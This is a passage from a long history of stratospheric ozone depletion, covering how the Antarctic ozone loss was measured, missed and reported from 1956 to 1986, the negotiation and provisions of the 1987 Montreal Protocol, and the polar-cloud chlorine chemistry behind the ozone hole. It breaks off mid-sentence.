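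Morrisette (1989), in *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion*, divides the history into a first stage, in which ozone was a domestic issue in the United States and a few other countries, and a second, in which it became an international one. The second stage began while the first was stalling. In 1981 the United Nations Environment Programme set up a working group to draft a treaty. Countries that had banned CFC sprays wanted others to do the same, while the European Community wanted a cap on production capacity. Each side proposed what it already did at home, which left the other to bear the cost.

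The delegates did not resolve this. In March 1985 they met in Vienna, where 20 nations signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, according to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*. Its members agreed to share research and set up a framework for negotiating controls later. The convention did not limit the production or use of any chemical.

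## How the Antarctic ozone loss was measured, missed and reported, 1956 to 1986

In May 1985, two months after the Vienna meeting, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published the first widely read evidence of a large ozone loss. Their paper, *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, reported that spring ozone had fallen steeply over Halley, the Survey's station at 76° south. The October average for 1980 to 1984 was about 30% below the average for 1957 to 1973, according to Solomon, Garcia and colleagues in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*. The fall had begun around 1976. Nobody reported it as a trend for about nine years, although a British ground instrument had recorded all of it and an American satellite most of it.

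### What a Dobson instrument measures

A Dobson spectrophotometer uses prisms to separate the two wavelengths of sunlight that it compares. The operator turns a dial that dims the brighter beam until the two match, then writes down the dial reading. The more ozone overhead, the bigger the difference between the beams:

log(*I*₁/*I*₂) = *K* − (*α*₁ − *α*₂)*μX* − *S*

Here *I*₁ and *I*₂ are the strengths of the two beams at the ground, *α*₁ and *α*₂ measure how strongly ozone absorbs each, and *X* is the ozone overhead. *S* corrects for light scattered by the air. The factor *μ* allows for slanting sunlight, which crosses more ozone than light from straight overhead. At Halley, *μ* is about 3.2 on 1 October, according to the British Antarctic Survey's *Metadata about the BAS ozone data*. Readings become less accurate when the sun is lower still, and *Provisional monthly mean ozone values for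 Halley between 1956 and 1985* (Shanklin, 2020) gives 6 September as the start of the main observing season.

*K* is the value the comparison would give above the atmosphere. Observers cannot measure it directly from the ground, so they take readings through a day when ozone is steady, plot them against *μ*, and extend the line back to *μ* = 0. The Halley team calibrated its instruments this way on site. Sending one abroad for comparison with the world standard would have interrupted the record for about two years, and the journey might have shifted the calibration anyway. Observers also measure two pairs of wavelengths and subtract one result from the other, which cancels many faults in the instrument.

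### The Halley record

Britain opened Halley in 1956 for the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide programme to measure the Earth. The ozone readings were meant to improve weather forecasts and test theories of how the atmosphere circulates, not to detect long-term change.

Dobson knew how ozone varied through the year at Spitsbergen, in the Arctic, and expected Halley to follow the same curve six months later. In the first season, the September and October readings were about 150 units lower than he expected. He suspected an observer's mistake or a faulty instrument until the values suddenly jumped to the expected level in November. When the same thing happened a year later, he accepted that the pattern was real. The polar vortex, a ring of strong winds that isolates the air over the pole in winter, lasts well into spring in the south and keeps ozone-rich air out.

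People have since cited Dobson's account to argue that the ozone hole existed in 1956 and so cannot be due to CFCs. Figures from the British Antarctic Survey, all in Dobson units, separate the natural difference between the poles from the later loss.

| Month | Expected at Halley from Spitsbergen | Normal at Halley, 1956–75 | Halley in 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 440 | 300 | 172 |
| September | 470 | 300 | 155 |
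| October | 450 | 300 | 149 |
| November | 400 | 330 | 181 |
| December | 350 | 350 | 260 |
| January | 320 | 320 | 278 |
| February | 300 | 300 | 265 |
| March | 280 | 280 | 245 |
| April | 280 | 280 | 242 |

The difference between the first two columns surprised Dobson, and the difference between the second and third is the ozone hole. The Survey also rejects a claim that a French station detected heavy depletion in 1958, because the station used a photographic method with errors of 20 to 50% and its results did not match readings taken with Dobson instruments at the same time.

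The October average was about 300 units up to 1975. Taking 30% off that norm gives about 210 for 1980–84, and the average in 1996 was 149. In hindsight, the Survey sees the first signs of the loss in the data for 1976, while Solomon and colleagues date its start to about 1975. The Survey did not suspect a loss until the end of the 1970s.

### How many low Octobers it takes

Low ozone in a single October is weak evidence of a long-term decline. In some years the polar vortex breaks up early and ozone-rich air flows in, while in others it lasts weeks longer. Bowman (1986) noted that this timing varies greatly and can have a large effect on monthly averages.

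A rough calculation shows how long a careful observer would have had to wait. Suppose October ozone fell in a straight line from 300 units in 1976 to 210 in 1982, the middle of the 1980–84 period. That is a loss of 15 units a year. Let *s* be the ordinary variation from one October to the next, measured as a standard deviation. After *k* low years, the average shortfall has a standard error of

*s* × √(1/*k* + 1/20)

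where 20 is the number of Octobers from 1956 to 1975 that make up the norm. Dividing the shortfall by this error shows how far it stands out. Chance alone would produce a ratio above 2 about once in 40 tries, and one above 3 about once in 700. The table assumes two values of *s* for illustration, 20 and 30 units.

| Low Octobers so far | Latest year | Average shortfall | Ratio if *s* = 20 | Ratio if *s* = 30 |
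|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1977 | 15 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1978 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1979 | 30 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1980 | 37.5 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1981 | 45 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

So an observer who plotted each October as it came in would have had a strong case after four or five low years, in 1980 or 1981. Someone searching all the months for anything unusual should have waited a little longer, because such a search produces more false alarms. Averaging also can't correct an instrument that reads low every year, so a second instrument would have been needed to rule that out.

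### Why the British team needed until 1984

Joseph Farman and R. A. Hamilton had processed the readings up to 1973, but later record sheets piled up, and nobody at the Survey was plotting the values for each October. Converting one measurement into an ozone amount took about ten minutes with log tables and a slide rule, according to Jonathan Shanklin's essay in the National Library of Scotland's *Back to the future*. Observers took up to a dozen measurements a day, so each day's readings could take two hours to convert.

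The Survey hired Shanklin, a physics graduate, in 1977, and processing the backlog was one of his several jobs. He told Norton (1999), in *Jon Shanklin*, that he started with the recent years and worked backwards. Typists confused ones with sevens. Observers at the station noted the time on the kitchen clock instead of universal time, or misread the dial as a mirror image and wrote 1020 for 980. Shanklin corrected the errors he could trace and deleted readings that made no sense. He thought the gap in processing may have helped him, because he saw new October readings next to much older ones. Someone who processed each season as it arrived would have had less reason to compare it with earlier years.

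Shanklin noticed the low October values while preparing a graph for a public open day. Newspapers were reporting that spray cans and Concorde might harm the ozone layer. He thought this absurd and wanted to reassure visitors by showing that ozone levels had not changed. Most of the record did look unchanged apart from the October values.

Farman was unconvinced. His work with Hamilton had shown that Antarctic ozone varied least from day to day in late summer and autumn, so that was the sensible time to look for a small trend. October ozone levels depended on when the vortex broke up. This was sound advice on the theory of the time, but it directed attention away from spring, the only season in which ozone was falling.

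The old instrument was another possible source of error. In the southern summer of 1981–82, Shanklin took a new Dobson, No. 123, to Halley and ran it beside the old one, No. 31, for the two weeks before the ship had to leave. The hut had room for only one instrument, so the other stood outside on the snow at about −12 °C, where the cold exposed an error in the manufacturer's temperature correction. After Shanklin fixed the error, the two instruments' readings agreed. Shanklin told Norton that the Survey had planned to buy the new instrument mostly for other reasons, though popular accounts say it was sent because of the low readings.

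A faulty instrument was also unlikely to have produced this pattern, because the October values fell while the March values did not, and monthly tests with standard lamps showed no seasonal drift. The observers changed every two years, so one person's habits could not explain the pattern either. Shanklin thought the calibration might be accurate only to within 10%, or about 30 units, but by then the fall was much larger.

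On 10 October 1983 he also wrote to NASA's Wallops Island centre to report that Halley was measuring about 200 units. He asked whether satellites agreed and wondered whether the eruption of El Chichón in Mexico the year before was responsible. Bhartia and McPeters, who both worked on NASA's satellite ozone data, traced the letter in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018). It went to a group that flew balloons, whose head forwarded it to a colleague, and there is no record that anyone told the satellite team at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Shanklin wrote separately to the centre that sent Halley its list of satellite overpasses and got no reply, according to his comment under *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (Gavin, 2017). But NASA had not yet processed that spring's data, so even a prompt reply could not have shown in 1983 whether the satellites agreed.

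On 2 November 1984 Shanklin wrote up the case for his colleagues, which finally persuaded them. Farman wanted an explanation for the numbers and would have kept checking, while Brian Gardiner checked the data's quality and pressed to publish.

### What the 1985 paper argued

The paper began with the forecasts of the time, which came mostly from one-dimensional models for 30° north that treat the atmosphere as a single column of air. These models predicted that changes in total ozone would stay small for at least another decade. People accepted the predictions by default as estimates for the whole world, which the Halley record showed was a mistake.

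Weather balloon measurements showed no change in winds or temperatures to match the fall in ozone, which counted against the idea that air currents had carried the ozone away. Farman and his colleagues proposed instead that chlorine from CFCs was destroying it, and that the extreme cold of the polar vortex made Antarctic ozone especially vulnerable. They were broadly right, though other scientists had to identify the chemical reactions involved.

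The evidence for the loss was much stronger than the evidence for its cause. The best-known chart plotted October ozone against the concentration of two CFCs, with the CFC axis upside down and its scale adjusted so that the points lined up. Shanklin admitted to Norton that he and his colleagues had arranged the match. CFC concentrations rose steadily over the period, so a similar adjustment could have matched them to anything that fell steadily.

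### Chubachi's measurements at Syowa

The Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi had reported low ozone values first. Chubachi made a special series of observations at the Syowa station between February 1982 and January 1983. Ozone was very low in September and October 1982, and balloon measurements showed that the loss was in the lower stratosphere. Chubachi presented the results on a poster at an ozone conference in Greece in 1984, and a Japanese polar institute published a version that December.

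According to a comment by Martin Heimann under Gavin's article, people at the conference told Chubachi to check the instrument's calibration. The results appeared without an explanation, and only in proceedings that few people read. They covered a single year, and Syowa's earlier record was patchy, so Chubachi could show that ozone had been low one spring but not that it was declining. The calculation above suggests that sceptics had good reason to doubt a single year's total, although such a deep loss in the lower stratosphere deserved further investigation. Shanklin had noticed low values in the routine Syowa figures in the international data books, but he heard of Chubachi's paper only long afterwards.

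### What NASA's software did with the low readings

NASA's software kept all its ozone readings and marked any below 180 Dobson units as possibly wrong. According to a popular story, however, NASA would have found the hole first if the software had not thrown the data away. The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim kept hearing a version that blamed modern statistical methods, but nobody who repeated it could supply any facts. In 1990 he asked NASA and printed the reply in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990). Richard McPeters, who led NASA's ozone processing team, wrote that the story began when a colleague answered a question wrongly on television.

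There was a limit because of how satellites measure ozone. NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite, launched in October 1978, carried two instruments that recorded ultraviolet sunlight reflected from the Earth. One of them, the Total Ozone Mapping Spectrometer, made about 50 million measurements a year. The reflected light depends on both the amount of ozone and how it is distributed by height, so the software had to assume a typical vertical profile. It chose from 21 profiles, with totals from 200 to 650 units, and could not reliably convert measurements far outside that range. McPeters pointed out that no one had reliably measured ozone below 180 units before 1983.

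October 1983 was the first month when the hole was deep enough for large numbers of readings to cross that limit. NASA was processing data about nine months late, so the team reached these readings in the middle of 1984 (its members and Gavin give dates from June to August). The number of flags jumped, and Bhartia and McPeters say that staff noticed within hours and soon ruled out a satellite fault. The team then looked for a ground station to compare with.

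Halley did not send its readings to the world ozone archive, so the satellite team compared its data with those from the American station at the South Pole. The Dobson instrument there had given a reading of about 300 units in October 1983, against less than 180 from the satellite. The South Pole figure was wrong because the operators had set the instrument to the wrong wavelengths, and the station's scientists withdrew it in 1986. The satellite team could not have known this and became cautious about its own correct data. South Pole readings for October 1984 then agreed with the satellite. In December the team submitted a summary for a conference in Prague the following August.

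To process the low values, the team extended its profiles below 200 units in a straight line. If *P*₂₀₀ and *P*₂₅₀ are the profiles with totals of 200 and 250 units, the profile for a lower total *X* is

*P*(*X*) = *P*₂₀₀ − ((200 − *X*)/50) × (*P*₂₅₀ − *P*₂₀₀)

For a total of 150 units this gives 2*P*₂₀₀ − *P*₂₅₀. Later balloon flights showed that the shape was wrong in the lower stratosphere. But the totals were close enough, and the first maps look much like modern reconstructions of the same days.

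Farman's account was less favourable to NASA. In an oral history quoted by a reader under Gavin's article, he said the software was flagging about 70% of the October data and no one was looking. Both accounts have limits, since Farman was not at Goddard and Bhartia and McPeters were defending their own team. The summary from December 1984 favours the NASA account, because it predates the British paper by five months and its title refers to "anomalously small ozone densities" in October 1983 and 1984.

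But this defence covers only 1983 and after. October ozone over Antarctica was already falling between 1979 and 1982, and the software did not flag most of those readings because they were above 180 units. Norton asked Shanklin about this, and he guessed that nobody had looked for a trend in the data. NASA also had reason to distrust small changes in the readings. Contamination degraded both instruments within a year of launch, and an international panel judged them unfit to track the slight losses that models predicted. The team found a correction only around 1983.

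In Prague in August 1985, Bhartia showed the first satellite map of the hole. Rowland passed a copy to the *New York Times*, which printed it in November, and the word "hole" came into public use. In August 1986 Richard Stolarski and colleagues at NASA published the satellite trend in *Nature*. Between 1979 and 1985, the October ozone minimum over Antarctica had fallen by 40% and the ring of higher ozone around it by 20%. Each year the loss developed during September, as the sun returned. The satellite values matched Halley's and showed that the loss covered the whole continent.

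### Where the nine years went

Roughly half of the delay was unavoidable. If ozone began to fall in 1976, ordinary variation would have hidden the decline until 1980 or 1981, even from a close observer. The backlog and doubts about the October readings accounted for most of the time from then to November 1984, and writing and review took another six months. The satellite team took 22 months from the spring of 1983 to give a public presentation, and spent about nine of those months waiting to use the computer.

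Few stations measured Antarctic ozone, so each doubt took longer to resolve. At the South Pole, the sun rises too late for a Dobson instrument to measure the worst of the loss. The Argentine Islands, Britain's other long-running Antarctic station, are near the edge of the vortex, where ozone can change by half from one day to the next. Britain also had an ozone station on South Georgia, but the Falklands War ended its observations in April 1982. Halley had a continuous record and was unusually well placed, because the hole is often off-centre towards the Atlantic. While Halley's data stayed in Cambridge, researchers elsewhere had no good substitute.

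The models also hindered detection by making large losses seem unlikely. Bhartia and McPeters recall that scientists expected total ozone to fall by only about 1% a decade worldwide. Shanklin and his colleagues assumed that their record would show nothing significant for 50 or 100 years. These expectations affected which month's data Farman trusted and which profiles NASA's programmers supplied.

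Dobson in 1956, Chubachi's audience and the satellite team all suspected the equipment first when they saw unusual readings. That suspicion is usually right, and the equipment at the South Pole was at fault in 1983. But people often checked for a fault by comparing readings with what they expected, and a real change fails that test just as a broken instrument does. Scientists needed an independent measurement to tell the two apart, which is why one operator's error at the Pole could delay NASA for months.

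Insecure funding caused little of the delay but could have made it much longer. In the early 1980s the Survey was looking for savings, and Shanklin recalled that ozone monitoring at Halley was a candidate for closure because nothing seemed to be changing.

Gavin argues that the discovery was not a fluke, because enough people were measuring polar ozone by then that NASA, the South Pole group or the Japanese would soon have found the loss if Farman's team had not. The dates support his argument. The satellite team had submitted its summary before the British paper appeared, and would have presented the hole in Prague three months after that paper. Two systems that different governments had built for different purposes found the same loss within a decade of its start.

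Halley's long record would still have been hard to replace. Some satellite researchers first suspected that the roughly 11-year solar cycle had caused the loss, but their own data covered little more than half a cycle, while Halley's covered more than two. Having two systems was also less of a safeguard than it seems, because NASA had designed Nimbus 7 to last one year, and the satellite was almost five years old when it recorded the hole in early October 1983. Both systems detected the loss partly because it was so large. If total ozone over Halley had fallen by the 1% a decade that models predicted for the world, or about 3 units, the loss would have taken more than 60 years to reach the 20 units assumed above for an ordinary year's variation.

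## Negotiating the Montreal Protocol, 1985 to 1987

The Vienna Convention set no limits on any chemical. Andersen, Rockström and colleagues report in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* that total emissions of ozone-depleting substances rose rapidly from 1985 to 1987.

Before resuming negotiations, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) held a two-part workshop, in Rome in May 1986 and in Leesburg, Virginia, that September, where experts could compare control schemes without committing their governments. Richard Benedick, the diplomat who led the US delegation in the later talks, chaired the second part.

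### From spray cans to total chlorine

In the earlier talks, one side had wanted to ban CFC sprays and the other to cap production capacity. At Leesburg, both ideas began to look too weak. UNEP's *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986) records the NASA scientist Robert Watson telling participants that ozone responds only to the total amount of chlorine in the stratosphere. It makes no difference which compound the chlorine came from, or whether people used that compound in a spray can, a refrigerator or a foam factory. Another speaker had modelled caps on production and limits on sprays and foams, and concluded that neither would stop chlorine from building up.

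John Hoffman of EPA supplied the most important numbers. Of 100 kg of CFC-11 released in 1987, 84 kg would still be in the air in 2000 and 56 kg in 2030, which implies an average lifetime of about 75 years. Because so little of the gas disappears each year, emissions would have to fall by 85% just to hold concentrations steady. Hoffman also argued on economic grounds that if the world could tolerate only so much chlorine, using a tonne of CFC to make egg cartons now would leave less for computer makers, who might want it later.

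Some participants still saw a case for waiting. An analyst from the Rand Corporation calculated that delay would cost less than early controls only if ozone depletion was unlikely. Watson advised delegates to leave the Antarctic losses out of their decisions for a year or two while scientists investigated.

### American industry accepts a limit

In the same month as the Leesburg workshop, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which DuPont had helped to organise against regulation, endorsed an international limit. It now held that large increases in CFCs would be unacceptable to future generations. DuPont took the same position. The change was real but narrow, because the companies offered to limit growth in CFCs, not to give them up. In 1987 DuPont was still telling Congress that there was no imminent crisis to justify unilateral regulation.

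The prospect of unilateral American controls helps explain the appeal of a treaty to American producers. EPA was under a court order to propose a decision on domestic rules, and senators had introduced bills that demanded extreme cuts. In *Action Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State*, John Negroponte warned colleagues in April 1987 that those bills were on hold only while the international talks made progress, and he expected courts and Congress to act alone if the talks failed. American producers had already lost sales to Europeans after the 1978 spray-can ban, and a treaty would at least restrict their competitors too.

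The Foreign Service Journal (2010) gives some of the credit to Benedick, who used the Leesburg workshop to persuade sceptical company representatives that the threat was real. That may have helped, but the legal pressure had been building for longer, and DuPont was earning little from CFCs. Once the talks were under way, State Department briefing notes described American industry as wanting a freeze as early as possible.

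### Near-elimination or a production limit

Formal negotiations opened in Geneva on 1 December 1986. Only 25 governments came, about half the number UNEP had expected, according to the American delegation's report, *Telegram From the Embassy in France to Multiple Recipients* (State Department, 1986). China and India, which had sent experts to Leesburg, did not attend.

The United States proposed a freeze, followed by scheduled cuts that might reach 95%, exempting only uses with no commercial substitute. Regular scientific reviews could speed up or slow down the schedule. The European Community offered much less. Its discussion paper *Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1986) suggested limiting production of CFC-11 and CFC-12, possibly at 1986 levels, and deciding on further measures after a review. The Community argued that a production limit was easy to enforce, since chemicals that were never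 made could not be released, whereas quotas on use would need trade data that did not exist.

That was a fair practical point, but the proposal also suited countries that already made CFCs. One delegate objected that it would give them a monopoly, according to UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986). Canada wanted to set a safe global limit on emissions and divide it among countries, weighting national income at 75% and population at 25%. A delegate from a developing country called this discriminatory. UNEP's governing council had asked for a protocol on CFCs, so experts split evenly over whether they were allowed to discuss halons, bromine compounds used mainly to put out fires.

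A second session, in Vienna in February 1987, ended without agreement on which CFCs to control or how far to cut them. The Community had asked for a postponement because its ministers would not meet until late March.

In April UNEP brought ozone modellers to Würzburg in West Germany to run the same nine scenarios. Their models gave similar results, projecting that ozone would fall by less than 2% by 2050 under a true global freeze on CFC emissions. Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who headed UNEP, told the third session, held in Geneva at the end of the month, that nobody could now use scientific disagreement as a reason to oppose controls. He then proposed a complete phase-out. The table compares his plan with the American strategy in a National Security Council paper, the Community's offer in UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987), and the treaty.

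| | Freeze at 1986 levels | First cut | Later cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, April 1987 | Up to 2 years after entry into force | 20% after 2–4 years | Up to 50% after 8–10 years and up to 95% after 14–16, depending on the science |
| Tolba, April 1987 | 1990 | 20% of the 1986 level every two years | Zero by 2000 |
| European Community, April 1987 | Within 2 years of entry into force | 20%, automatic | Only if members later decide |
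| Treaty, September 1987 | July 1989 | 20% from July 1993 | 50% in total from July 1998, unless members vote to stop it |

The Community defended its proposed 20% cut as the strictest that most countries would accept, and argued that going further would be pointless if large producers then refused to sign. Japan also warned against strict measures, and wanted all members to have access to substitute technology so that no country could monopolise it. The Community was less united than its offer suggested. West Germany's delegate told the session that scientists would probably prove the link between CFCs and harm to health only when it was too late to act.

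By the end of the week, delegates broadly agreed on a freeze for CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-113 and on the 20% cut. They still disagreed about a further 30% cut.

### The dispute in Washington

American support for deep cuts was recent and insecure. In 1985 Allen Wallis, the State Department's senior economic official, had opposed even the Vienna Convention because it was meant to lead to international regulation. He nevertheless approved the November 1986 instructions, which called for cuts of up to 95%. Early in 1987 a group of officials led by Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, began to question the science again. By April, staff at several agencies wanted to accept the European position.

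*Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (National Security Archive, 2024), which follows the argument through declassified papers, reports Secretary of State George Shultz's warning that a reversal would reopen the whole negotiation. In May the president's economic advisers, initially sceptical, concluded that the benefits of controls far outweighed the costs. The Senate voted 80 to 2 for a resolution supporting an automatic 50% cut.

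In June the Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet committee, sent Reagan a list of options. Only the State Department and EPA wanted the further 30% cut to happen automatically unless two-thirds of the members voted against it. Six agencies wanted to require a majority vote in favour, and three, including Interior, wanted no second cut in the schedule. On 18 June Reagan wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." By 24 June he had initialled State and EPA's preferred option on every disputed point.

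Nobody knows exactly why Reagan decided as he did. Benedick credited Shultz, the Archive adds the economists' analysis, and some scholars have pointed out that surgeons removed skin cancers from Reagan in 1985 and 1987. EPA's administrator, Lee Thomas, told TIME that business support for alternatives to CFCs had mattered to the president. American policy depended on one undecided man in one week, which lends some support to the near-miss reading, but Reagan was choosing between a stronger and a weaker treaty. Every agency supported the freeze, and most also wanted the 20% cut to be automatic. If Reagan had sided with Hodel, the likely result would have been a slower start, with Congress and the courts still pressing for American cuts.

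The Community held out through the summer and encouraged Japan and the Soviet Union to do the same, although Belgium and Denmark quietly backed the American position. At Montreal in September, the Americans caused a late dispute because they wanted the treaty to take effect only after countries with nearly all of the world's CFC production had ratified it. Diplomats complained to the *Los Angeles Times* that any country with a tenth of production could then block the treaty (*U.S. Move May Stall Ozone-Layer Treaty*). The conference settled on a lower threshold and adopted the treaty on 16 September 1987.

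### What the treaty required

The original text, printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), covers five CFCs and three halons.

Members had to limit both production and consumption of CFCs, which gave each side part of what it wanted. The Europeans got their production limit, while the consumption limit kept importing countries from depending on what producers chose to export. Producers could exceed their limit by 10%, and later by 15%, partly to supply developing countries. European Community members could meet the consumption limit jointly.

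Using 1986 as the base year removed the incentive for countries to expand production before the treaty took effect. Experts at Leesburg had already noticed that talk of a freeze gave countries a reason to build factories quickly. The Soviet Union objected to naming 1986, and the final text allowed countries to count some plants already under construction.

The 50% cut would take effect unless two-thirds of the members voting, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, opposed it. Halons were subject only to a freeze, starting in 1992.

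Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg per person a year could delay every step by ten years, as long as they stayed below that level. Delegates from Argentina and elsewhere had argued that industrial countries had caused most of the problem and should bear most of the burden. The delay was meant to bring poorer countries in, but the ceiling was generous, since average world use was about 0.16 kg per person. If all developing countries, with roughly 3.8 billion people, had reached the ceiling, they would have used over 1.1 million tonnes a year, more than the whole world made of the main CFCs in 1985. The text permitted this, though nobody expected it to happen within ten years.

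The treaty restricted trade with non-members to discourage countries from staying outside it. Within a year of the treaty taking effect, members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members. They also had to list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, with the aim of banning those imports too, and study whether they could ban imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as computer chips.

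The treaty would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least 11 countries representing two-thirds of 1986 world consumption had ratified it. This protected early members from having to make cuts while large competitors carried on, and it kept most individual producers from delaying the treaty on their own. The United States nearly had a veto because it used almost a third of the total.

The most unusual provisions dealt with later changes. Members had to convene panels of scientific, environmental, technical and economic experts and review the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that. They could then tighten the cuts for any listed chemical without a new treaty. If they could not reach consensus, they could decide by a two-thirds majority that represented at least half of the members' consumption of the listed chemicals. The decision took effect six months after members were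 notified and bound all of them, including any that had voted against it. A reluctant government could have declined to ratify an ordinary amendment. Adding a new chemical still required the Vienna Convention's slower amendment procedure.

### How a country counts its consumption

Each chemical has an ozone-depleting potential, which compares the ozone destroyed by a kilogram of it with the ozone destroyed by a kilogram of CFC-11. The 1987 values were 1.0 for CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-114, 0.8 for CFC-113 and 0.6 for CFC-115. Halons ranged from 3 to 10. For each group of chemicals,

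consumption = Σ (potential × (production + imports − exports))

Here is an imaginary country in 1986, in thousands of tonnes:

| | Production | Imports | Exports | Net | Potential | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 40 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 1.0 | 30 |
| CFC-12 | 50 | 5 | 15 | 40 | 1.0 | 40 |
| CFC-113 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 25 | 0.8 | 20 |
| Total | | | | | | 90 |

This country's consumption limit was 90 from July 1989, 72 from July 1993 and 45 from July 1998. To get from 90 to 72, it could cut 18,000 tonnes of CFC-12, 22,500 tonnes of CFC-113, or any mixture with the same ozone-depleting weight, so it could start with whatever was cheapest to replace. It could not use cuts in halons to keep using more CFCs, because members had to meet the limits for the two groups separately.

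From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members when calculating their consumption. If all 10,000 tonnes of this country's CFC-11 exports went to a non-member, its calculated consumption would rise from 90,000 to 100,000 tonnes, and it would have to cut 28,000 tonnes instead of 18,000.

The weights also showed why halons mattered. The world made only about 20,000 tonnes of the two main halons in 1985, but by the scientific working group's figures, that amount could destroy as much ozone as 130,000 tonnes of CFC-11, about the same as all the CFC-113. The group considered the halon values provisional. The treaty did not control carbon tetrachloride or methyl chloroform, a solvent with an ozone depletion potential of only 0.1 but production of 550,000 tonnes.

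### What a 50% cut would have done

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed on the first day. The Soviet Union followed in December. China and India did not sign.

The treaty would have slowed the rise of chlorine without stopping it, and delegates had the information to know this. If an 85% cut in emissions holds CFC concentrations steady, natural removal must equal about 15% of current emissions. After the treaty's 50% cut, an amount equal to 35% of the original emissions would still accumulate each year, down from 85%. Concentrations would keep rising at about two-fifths of the old rate and level off only at a little over three times the 1986 amount. This assumes that every country made the cut. Growth in developing countries and non-member states would have raised the total.

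Negotiators could accept this because the models forecast a loss of only two per cent of the ozone layer, or about 6 Dobson units. Over Halley, October ozone had already fallen by about 90 units, and the models could not explain why. The people signing in Montreal did not know whether chlorine was responsible, or whether ozone was also declining over the Northern Hemisphere, where most of them lived. They also lacked proven substitutes for some uses, including some of the American defence department's uses of CFC-113. An expedition was in Antarctica that month to find the cause of the hole. It finished its work in October, a few weeks after the signing, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*.

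## Finding the cause of the ozone hole and tightening the controls, 1986 to 1992

By the end of 1986 atmospheric scientists had three competing explanations for the ozone hole: CFCs, solar activity and winds. If solar activity or winds were responsible, cutting CFCs would not bring the ozone back.

### Sun, wind or chlorine

Callis and Natarajan proposed that the sun had caused the ozone hole. Solar activity had peaked around 1980, and they argued that this had produced unusual amounts of nitrogen oxides very high in the atmosphere. During the dark polar winter these gases could sink into the stratosphere, and when the sun returned they would destroy ozone through the cycle Crutzen had described in 1970.

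Several meteorologists suspected that air movements caused the hole. Air over Antarctica normally sinks and brings ozone down with it. If spring sunlight warmed the very cold air enough to make it rise, ozone-poor air would follow it up from below, and the amount of ozone overhead would drop without any being destroyed. Supporters of this idea had to explain why the decline had started in the 1970s, and they suggested volcanic particles or a change in sea temperatures.

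Farman's team had blamed chlorine but knew of no reaction that could work fast enough. Solomon and colleagues supplied one in 1986. Their paper proposed that hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate react with each other on the particles of polar stratospheric clouds, which are far more common over Antarctica than elsewhere:

- HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

Rowland was a co-author. In his laboratory in 1984, this reaction had finished within a second on the walls of its container. In the stratosphere, it would happen on cloud particles instead.

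The three theories led to different predictions. *Polar Ozone* (Grose, O'Neill and colleagues) and *Observations and Theories Related to Antarctic Ozone Changes* (Hartmann, Watson and colleagues) set them out in detail.

| | Solar activity | Rising air | Chlorine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the largest loss | High in the stratosphere | About 10–20 km | About 10–20 km |
| Nitrogen oxides | High | – | Low |
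| Chlorine monoxide (ClO) | – | – | Very high |
| Gases from the lower atmosphere, such as nitrous oxide | – | Increase as ozone falls | Steady |
| Cooling of the stratosphere | – | Before or during the ozone loss | After it |
| Later years | Recovery as the sun quietens | Depends on climate | Worse as CFCs accumulate |

In 1986 most of these rows would have had no observed values, because scientists had measured little in the Antarctic stratosphere apart from ozone and temperature.

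### How polar clouds free the chlorine

The process begins in winter, when the polar vortex traps air over Antarctica in darkness for months. The Arctic has a vortex too, but stronger atmospheric waves disturb it and mix in warmer air, keeping it nearly 10 °C warmer on average.

Below about −78 °C, nitric acid and water freeze together into cloud particles. At about −84 °C, larger particles of water ice form and fall about 2 km a week. They can carry off more than 80% of the nitric acid, and with it most of the nitrogen that would otherwise interfere with the chlorine.

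The reservoir compounds then react on the particles. Laboratory experiments published in late 1987 showed that hydrogen chloride dissolves in ice and moves easily through it, so a chlorine nitrate molecule that lands on the surface soon meets one. At least one landing in 20 led to a reaction. Hartmann and colleagues estimate the time this takes in a cloud as

*t* = 1/(*k* × *v* × *g*)

where *k* measures how much particle surface the cloud offers, *v* is the speed of the gas molecules and *g* is the share of collisions that cause a reaction. With *k* between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ per cm, *v* at about 10⁴ cm per second and *g* at 0.05, the answer is between six hours and just over two days. An Antarctic winter gives the clouds far longer than that.

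The reaction releases chlorine gas but leaves the nitric acid in the cloud particles. This removes the nitrogen dioxide that would otherwise turn chlorine monoxide back into harmless chlorine nitrate.

Nothing much happens to ozone until the sun returns in late August and September. Sunlight then splits the chlorine gas into atoms, which attack ozone and form ClO. The cycle Molina and Rowland described in 1974 would stop there, for lack of free oxygen atoms. In 1987 Luisa and Mario Molina pointed to a way around this, in which two ClO molecules join to form a dimer, Cl₂O₂:

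- 2 × (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂)
- ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂ (a bystander molecule carries off the surplus energy)
- Cl₂O₂ + light → Cl + ClOO
- ClOO → Cl + O₂
- Net result: 2 O₃ → 3 O₂

Both chlorine atoms come out unchanged. As long as there is enough light to break up the dimers, the slowest step is the meeting of two ClO molecules, and each meeting costs two ozone molecules. The rate of loss is therefore

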